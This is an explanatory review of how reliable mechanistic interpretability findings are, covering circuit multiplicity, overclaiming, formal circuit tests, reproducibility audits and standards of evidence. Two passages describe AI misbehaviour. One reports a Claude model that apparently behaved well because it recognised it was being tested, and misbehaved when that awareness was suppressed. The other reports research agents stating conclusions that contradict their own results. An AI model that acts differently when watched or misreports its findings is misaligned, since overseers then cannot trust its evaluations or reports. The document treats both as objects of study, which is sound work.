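The proof shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The paper's experiments did find some. They used the same kind of sentence about two people and an algorithm that first checks which person the sentence mentions again. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights. A flexible mapping could also match it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

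Random networks are therefore as important a control here as they are for probes. Limiting the mapping to rotations and other simple linear changes also helps. In the paper's largest model, linear mappings approached a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But this limit assumes that networks store information linearly, so researchers who rely on it could miss information stored in other ways. The paper offers no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be.

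### Would another researcher reach the same conclusion?

Researchers usually choose one set of methods and report the circuit it finds, rather than listing every circuit that fits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much the choice of methods matters for GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would describe the same system differently.

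Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the rule for setting circuit size. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and how widely it was spread across the network's components.

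The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Using the same measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

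Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Nearly a fifth of all pairs consisted of one of the smallest circuits and one of the largest, and such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its connections. Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of the same size and removed any mention of size from the statements. Even then, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about which layers were mainly responsible. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38.2%, so the search methods were more consistent than chance but still often gave conflicting answers.

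The study covers only one model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from one of its four measures of success. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not yet run it.

Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) lists of random words in which the first five words appeared again at the end. The models had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, and extracted three circuits per set from each model, for a total of 75.

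Most of the difference between the circuits had little to do with frequency, although they looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency ranges shared an average of only 36.6% of their connections, but repeating the search with new words from the same range gave circuits that shared 38.5%.

Makou and colleagues then took connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range and added them to the connections that all the circuits shared. The added connections helped with words outside that range 81–97% as much as with words in it, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with words in it. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between frequency ranges also gave no evidence of different computations.

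To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the same procedure distinguished them. As another check, they kept only the connections that the search had selected. A more common approach is to keep everything that the selected components sent out, but this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

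Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* can't all be versions of one mechanism, because they succeed and fail on different sentences. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement, given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

This answer is weaker than it seems. Accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes, and circuits that inaccurate may not have captured the model's mechanism at all. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time but still agreed no better than chance on the remaining errors. However, two versions of the same mechanism could make different mistakes, especially if each is missing different minor connections.

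The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the search method and the size of the circuits. It would be more informative to test, using only Mahale's most accurate circuits, whether the connections unique to one circuit do the same job when added to another.

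## How often do claims about networks outrun their evidence?

Nobody appears to have counted how many functional stories survive causal testing. Such a count would need a representative list of stories, tests that suit all of them, and an agreed definition of survival. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from interpretability papers. They also searched for attempts to replicate each claim, but published no totals.

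Many of the results that a census would need are hard to find. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that replications, criticisms and negative results often appear only in blog posts, social media threads, chat servers or private messages. They also describe a case that would be hard to classify, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

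The existing counts measure how researchers word their claims, whether they state their assumptions, whether a few well-known circuits pass formal tests, and whether a project's code runs and reproduces the reported results.

### Does the wording match the method?

Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the field's main methods. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once based on what the method could show and once based on how the claim was worded. They treated "predicts" as a claim about association and "mediates" as a claim about the effect of an intervention. They put "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top rung, because a reader could take these words to mean the network works this way and no other.

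Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded on a higher rung than their method (95% confidence interval about 44–63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper called the result of activation patching "the circuit". 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, for example when a paper reported a successful probe as showing that a model "encodes" something. Overclaiming was almost as common elsewhere as in abstracts, so the lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

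Claude Opus 4.5 scored the claims for the main results, using categories defined by people, who also checked some of the work. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then scored the same claims using a fixed prompt. The share of claims they scored as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and Opus 4.5's figure fell to 41.9%. All seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of claims.

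The figure also depends on how literally readers take ordinary phrases. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional wording, such as "the" in "the circuit", the rate fell to 47.0%. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently. They score it on the top rung, but in a checklist for authors in the same paper, they treat "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe could support.

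None of this shows that the claims are false, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the scoring said it had "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. That wording was stronger than the paper's methods supported, but several other groups have replicated its findings.

### Do papers state what they assume?

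A causal claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out one explanation. For example, someone who uses activation patching to locate a mechanism assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such assumptions in ten hand-picked papers. No paper had a section stating them. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five papers used a good score on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separately stating what else had to be true.

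Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text contains such a section, so this result adds little to the first. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions; their agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

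Researchers may have tested an assumption even if their paper has no section on it. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and Lin and Liu score the study as having no test that could count against its assumptions. One assumption Lin and Liu list for this kind of study is that the circuit includes every relevant pathway. But Wang and colleagues did test their circuit for completeness and reported sets of heads for which it failed.

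### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to a count of which stories survive, though it covers only six circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had built from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks:

- *Induction*: continuing a repeated sequence in a small transformer.
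- *Names*: choosing the right name in GPT-2 small, as studied by Wang and colleagues.
- *Years*: completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, also in GPT-2 small.
- *Docstrings*: predicting the next variable name in the description of a Python function, in a small transformer.

Each circuit faced three strict tests. The *equivalence* test compares the circuit's score on the task with the full network's, input by input. If $s$ is the score, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the network, the circuit should satisfy

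$$\left|\,P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1,$$

which means that it should beat the network on between 40% and 60% of inputs. For the *independence* test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the network still tends to do well on the same inputs as the full network. If it does, the circuit has left out something relevant. The *minimality* test adds random connections to the circuit and measures how much removing them matters. Each of the circuit's own connections should matter more than at least 90% of these.

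| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

*Results of the three strict tests.*

None of the circuits from trained networks passed all three tests, but the equivalence test is an odd measure of closeness. It would fail a circuit that scored very slightly below the network on every input, yet pass one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test found no clear evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

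Easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful to GPT-2 small than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The other two were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as their models. Researchers had therefore found parts of the network that matter for these tasks, even if the boundaries were wrong. For example, about half the connections in the circuit for years could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

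A newer test is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the network. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the original circuit for names on sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly and on sentences that it gets wrong. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the remaining 84.8% of the model's errors.

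An average over all sentences would hardly show this problem, because the model rarely errs on this task. In one of the study's test sets, it made only 225 errors on 26,000 sentences. The circuit's overall faithfulness in the main comparison was about 96%.

Models tend to make mistakes when they are nearly undecided, so a small inaccuracy in a circuit could easily change the answer. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap remained for every circuit they tested on names, but it shrank in several other tasks and in some cases disappeared.

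They then searched for what the circuit for names had left out. After they restored 63 contributions from attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new sentences, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's successes at the task reasonably well but its failures poorly, because it omitted parts of the model that push it towards the wrong name.

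An automatic search found a docstring circuit without this weakness. The circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### What happens when someone reruns the code?

Reviewers usually read an interpretability paper without running its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether the conclusions follow from them. They applied it to 30 projects. Ten were published studies by human researchers, and another AI agent had produced the other 20. Half of those 20 tried to replicate known findings, and half addressed open questions.

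More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the plan, results and conclusions fit together. This doesn't show that 90% of the findings were wrong, or even that they failed to replicate. A project with dozens of working steps could fail because of one error, and the agents that wrote the projects often fixed such errors in the next step. The reproducibility checks also penalised repetitive code, and human experts agreed with the evaluating agent about repetition in only 30–40% of projects. A check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs.

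Code most often failed to run because packages were missing, a model failed to load, or activations had a different shape from the one the code required. One published project, on how language models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook file that could not be opened. Another, on erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for its probes and for its tests of resistance to attack.

The clearest failure to replicate came from an agent's project on how a model completes acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but it was 0.72 in the rerun. The corrected number was better for the circuit, but readers of the report couldn't have known that the original code used only the first 20 examples.

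Some agents drew conclusions that contradicted their own results. One that tried to replicate the circuit for names wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from the published work. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

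Both of those conclusions came from AI agents, so they aren't evidence of how often human researchers make such mistakes. Six of the ten published projects passed the check for measures of uncertainty, compared with none of the 20 agent projects. But the pass rates over all the checks were similar, at 79% for published projects and 75–76% for the two groups of agent projects.

The full evaluator, which could run the code, agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, while versions that couldn't run it agreed on only about 45%. The full evaluator also found 51 problems that the experts had missed, but it overlooked 20 of the 87 that the experts found. The experts were three of the study's authors, and each project had only one expert assessor.

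### Which stories get published, and which get tested?

Successful stories are easier to publish than failed ones, and nobody knows how many failed stories interpretability researchers have left unpublished. Medicine has better records because researchers often have to register trials before running them. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), which discusses reproducibility across the sciences, cites an analysis of 105 registered antidepressant trials. About half had positive results. Researchers published 98% of the positive trials but only 48% of the negative ones, and they reported ten of the negative trials as positive by leaving out or switching outcomes. About 80% of the published trials therefore looked positive, and other papers cited these three times as often as the rest.

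There is no reason to assume that the figures for interpretability are similar, but researchers in the field have plenty of room for the same kind of selection. They can choose the behaviour, the inputs, the measure and the examples to display, and Lan and colleagues list hand-picked examples among the field's common pitfalls. A vivid example can also become better known than how often it occurs. The rabbit couplet, for instance, is better known than the poems in which the same researchers found no features for a planned word.

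Some researchers now register their predictions before running experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted this practice after its own replication crisis. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, registered its main predictions in advance and then repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on a second collection of text. One effect, involving line breaks, didn't carry over, so the paper limited that claim to the first collection. Without the second collection, the effect would probably have looked general.

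Selection also affects which claims are found to fail, because famous stories attract the hardest tests. Researchers have checked GPT-2 small's circuit for names with different ablations, flexible mappings, thousands of alternative analyses, three statistical tests and a search for its missing errors. Hardly any other circuit has been tested as much. It would be surprising if a circuit passed all of these tests, and a less famous one with a clean record may just have been tested less. GPT-2 small is also popular partly because it is small and easy to work with, so the pattern of failures comes from an unusual sample of networks.

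Critics also have a reason to publish selectively, since a paper that overturns a famous result is more interesting than one that confirms it. Mitchell tried and failed to disprove the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. That failure is useful evidence for the claim, but it appeared as a remark in an essay, so a survey of published refutations would have missed it.

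## What should be required before a story is accepted?

Most of the problems described so far have known remedies, and several groups of researchers have published lists of what a good claim needs. An example makes these lists easier to compare. Suppose a researcher reports that "head H copies names" after removing each of a small language model's 144 attention heads in turn and testing the model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing H did the most damage. H and all the numbers given for it below are invented.

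### Six requirements and an imaginary head

The researcher should start with a rival story that makes a different prediction. Leavitt and Morcos put clear, falsifiable hypotheses first among their recommendations. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it is. A good rival here is that H copies any noun that appears only once. If so, removing H should do just as much harm to "He washed the cup and the spoon, dried the spoon and then dried the".

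The researcher should also write down in advance which results would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that this prevents authors from narrowing a failed claim to fit the data without saying so.

The next requirement is to test whether components are necessary, by noising them, and whether they are sufficient, by denoising them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a small circuit that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace". One head passes on the information that "Nobel" came earlier, and a neuron combines this with "Peace". Noising the head, the neuron or the vectors for the two words breaks the circuit, so all of them are necessary. But denoising restores the behaviour only when applied to the neuron. A researcher who used denoising alone would find the neuron but miss the head and the word vectors that feed into it.

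Controls show whether an effect is specific to H. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares circuits with random ones, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other controls that are easy to run, such as randomising one block of the network or shuffling the labels.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that random directions can be too easy to beat. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the cue when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model uses the cue again while it writes the explanation.

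In the most promising case, a direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and editing it affected the explanation more than editing a comparable random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the model might use it in a way the experiment couldn't detect.

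A similar control for H is to patch in its output from a sentence about Anna. If H copies names, "Anna" should become more likely, and a patch from a sentence about Tom shouldn't have that effect.

The researcher also needs new inputs, especially because H was the best of 144 candidates on the original sentences. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop the methods, another to settle the remaining choices, and a third for a single final analysis. Lan and colleagues suggest requiring every confirmed claim to pass its tests on inputs unlike those that led to it.

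Using more than one type of ablation guards against results that depend on the replacement values. Asiaee recommends trying both weak and strong interventions. In one of his tests, three measures of an explanation's fidelity roughly agreed when he swapped up to 20% of its units between inputs. When he swapped half of them, one measure gave 0.67 and another 0.58.

Finally, the claim needs a stated scope. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to say whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. "Head H copies names", for example, doesn't specify which model or what kind of sentence it applies to.

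| Requirement | Standard set in advance | Made-up result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival story | Loss on objects is under a quarter of the loss on names | 36% on objects, 40% on names | Fail |
| Necessity | Noising H causes a loss of at least 25% | 40% | Pass |
| Sufficiency | Denoising H alone restores at least 50% | 15% | Fail |
| Random heads | H matters more than any of 20 random heads | 40%, against 9% at most | Pass |
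| Specific name | A patch about Anna raises the logit of "Anna" more than other patches do | +1.2, against +0.1 | Pass |
| Fresh inputs | Loss of at least 25% on new names and in news articles | 38% on new names, 6% in news articles | Pass on names, fail on articles |
| Other ablations | Loss of at least 25% with averages and with zeros | 37% and 44% | Pass |
| Stated scope | The claim specifies the model, inputs and measure | It specifies none of them | Fail |

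*"Loss" is how much of the model's preference for the correct word disappears. Apart from the choice of H, every result comes from fresh sentences.*

The original claim fails, but the results fit a narrower story that, in short sentences with two candidates, H helps to copy whichever noun appears once, and other parts of the model help too. Because the researcher thought of this story after seeing the results, it needs its own test on new sentences.

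### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder to match claims to evidence. Let $h$ be the output of head H, $\tilde h$ a replacement for it, and $y$ the model's answer.

1. *Association* asks whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If so, the output of H helps to predict the answer, but H may not affect the answer at all.
2. *Intervention* asks whether $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differs from $p(y)$. If so, replacing the output of H changes the answers, on average, for the sentences tested. That doesn't make H the only mechanism or show that it works the same way elsewhere.
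3. *Counterfactual* questions concern one case. The model answered "Mary" to a particular sentence $x_0$. Would it have answered differently if H had produced $\tilde h$?

A researcher can try to answer the counterfactual question by running the same sentence again with H changed, but it is hard to decide what else should stay the same. If backup heads take over when H is removed, the answer depends on whether the researcher blocks them. According to Joshi and colleagues, it is an open question under what conditions activation patching gives the right counterfactual answer.

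They also want researchers to say which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They call such a group an equivalence class, and compare it to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet. In the same way, the researcher couldn't distinguish "H copies names" from "H copies any noun that appears once" until they tried sentences about objects.

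*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives testing instead of picking one. It also points out that researchers can't narrow down the explanations by asking fewer questions, since dropping a test can only let more of them survive.

How fine-grained an explanation needs to be depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a simple classifier can work even if its directions mix several concepts. Steering requires separating one concept's directions from those of others, and editing knowledge requires isolating individual elements.

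### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu, who found no section on identification assumptions in any paper they checked, propose that authors who use causal language should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
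4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

One assumption about head H is that removing it doesn't change the other heads' outputs. The researcher could test this by holding those outputs fixed while removing H. If the loss then rose from 40% to 70%, the 40% figure would have understated H's contribution, because other heads had been compensating.

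Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification." The 40% loss shows what happened when the researcher intervened, but concluding that H copies names requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu also give the example of sparse autoencoders, where attributing behaviour to individual features assumes that the autoencoder has found the network's own basic units. Later researchers found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The original papers had never stated the assumption, so readers had no warning of what would follow if it failed.

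The proposal borrows from economics, where authors routinely state such assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this hasn't ended disputes there. They also discuss the objection that the new sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from checklists filled in as a formality. Boilerplate seems a serious risk, since an author can list an assumption without seriously trying to test it. Still, a written assumption gives critics something specific to check.

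### Many candidates and repeated looks

Suppose a researcher tests 20 heads that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If a researcher independently tests 144 heads that have no real effect, each at a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9%, and about seven would pass on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of heads tested, which gives 0.25% for 20 heads. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%, but makes real effects easier to miss. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a head using one set of sentences and test only that head on another set.

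Checking results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a researcher checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 runs and stops as soon as the results look good, each check is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the researcher had fixed the number of runs in advance.

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, published in July 2026, solves this problem. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and gives each run a score from 0 to 1. The aim is to estimate the true average score, $\theta$. After each run $n$, the method calculates an interval $C_n$ such that

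$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the interval after every run and stop at any time.

The simplest version spreads the permitted error over all possible looks. It allows an error of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at run $n$, and these amounts add up to exactly $\delta$ over an endless series of runs. The interval is the observed average plus or minus

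$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

After 1,000 runs, the interval that allows for repeated checks of the results is ±0.095, about twice as wide as the ±0.043 interval for a number of runs fixed in advance.

A second version needs far fewer runs. For every possible average $m$, it tracks a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets against $m$ at odds that would be fair if $m$ were correct. A gambler betting against the true average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method rules out any value whose gambler reaches $20. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little.

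Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 small's circuit for names, scoring how much patching restored the model's normal preference for the correct name. For a 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 runs to certify an average score of at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

Certified Interventional Fidelity also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they expect to expose failures, and reweights the results so that the estimate still applies to the original claim. They must still draw the inputs at random from the declared distribution. If they search through many candidates, they need a separate correction, such as dividing the 5% among the candidates.

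However, five circuits with between 3 and 13 heads all scored between 0.959 and 0.972, so a certified score doesn't show which circuit is correct. The score is also capped at 1, or full recovery, which hides circuits that overshoot. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so it can show that a score is reliably high but not that the story behind it is true.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

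Some researchers think the field should worry less about finding a single correct mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal such as making advanced AI safe.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model.

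The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also supports this approach. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs that reproduced activations more accurately, but couldn't say what a better score meant in practice. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers based on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

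Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a result that looks useful still needs a control.

The Sonnet example gives some support to both sides. Subtracting the direction clearly changed the test results, which was useful to know. But the claim that the model had behaved well because it noticed the tests is a functional story, and a rival explanation is that the edit itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy, and it counts testing a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so the two sides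 are closer than they appear.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, arguing that judging research by its expected benefits discourages the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

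*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the search for a true mechanism. It argues that the structure a network learns contains an explanation of what the network does. A story should therefore match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation must be unique and whether a unique one is possible. In their tiny logic networks, the typical number of valid circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. They note that physics also has alternative formulations that make identical predictions, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. The networks they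 tested are far smaller than language models, and the researchers leave open whether the problem shrinks with size.

Before a functional story is accepted, the evidence should rule out explanations that contradict its main claim. Ruling out every other explanation seems too much to ask of most stories. For example, someone who says that H copies names needs to rule out the possibility that it copies nouns in general, but they needn't decide among thousands of possible circuits if H copies names in all of them.

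### What makes one explanation better than another?

When several explanations remain, researchers need a way to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to provide one. They first require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make predictions that could fail. They then compare explanations by various virtues, three of which they consider especially important.

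*Simplicity* can mean a short description, a short program or a small number of parts, and these measures can disagree. *Fruitfulness* is success on data that the author didn't have when devising the explanation. An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes make it worse. More precisely, it is at a local maximum of

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

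Suppose the researcher responds to the test on objects by claiming that H copies names and kitchen utensils. This claim fits the data, but the researcher added utensils only to keep the original story from failing the test, and could have added garden tools just as easily. The claim that H copies the noun that appears once fits both results without an exception and predicts what H will do with new nouns.

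These virtues can't always determine which explanation to accept, partly because the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two equally simple explanations that mirror each other, so a general preference for simplicity wouldn't favour either one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current work on circuits is weak at unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time instead of looking for principles that cover many.

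### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence required depends on how the story will be used. For a research lead, one striking result from patching or probing can be enough. If the lead is wrong, researchers lose some time, and strict requirements at this stage could stop them from exploring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its framework. The author should still label the result as a lead, so that others don't cite it as a finding.

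A scientific claim should meet all six requirements within its stated scope, state its assumptions, and correct for how many candidates the researcher considered and how many times they looked at the data. A claim doesn't have to assert sufficiency or uniqueness, and "H contributes to copying" needs less evidence than "H is the mechanism for copying". When a researcher can't run one of the tests, Lan and colleagues suggest estimating how uncertain the claim remains.

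A safety assurance needs much more evidence. A company might plan to switch off H to stop a model from repeating customers' names. The model would keep 60% of its preference for the right name and might still give it most of the time. H also has little effect in news articles, so the company would need to test the model on the kinds of text it will be given in use, including attempts to get round the safeguard.

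Passing every test still leaves some risk. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the tests, which is least likely when someone is trying to break the system.

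*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability results should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict future behaviour. It says that none of four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three standards.

A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than any number of tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a network into a proof that its accuracy can't fall below some level on a given set of inputs. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy, so the proof also measures the explanation's quality. In 2025, they regarded compact proofs as a gold standard but wrote that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.
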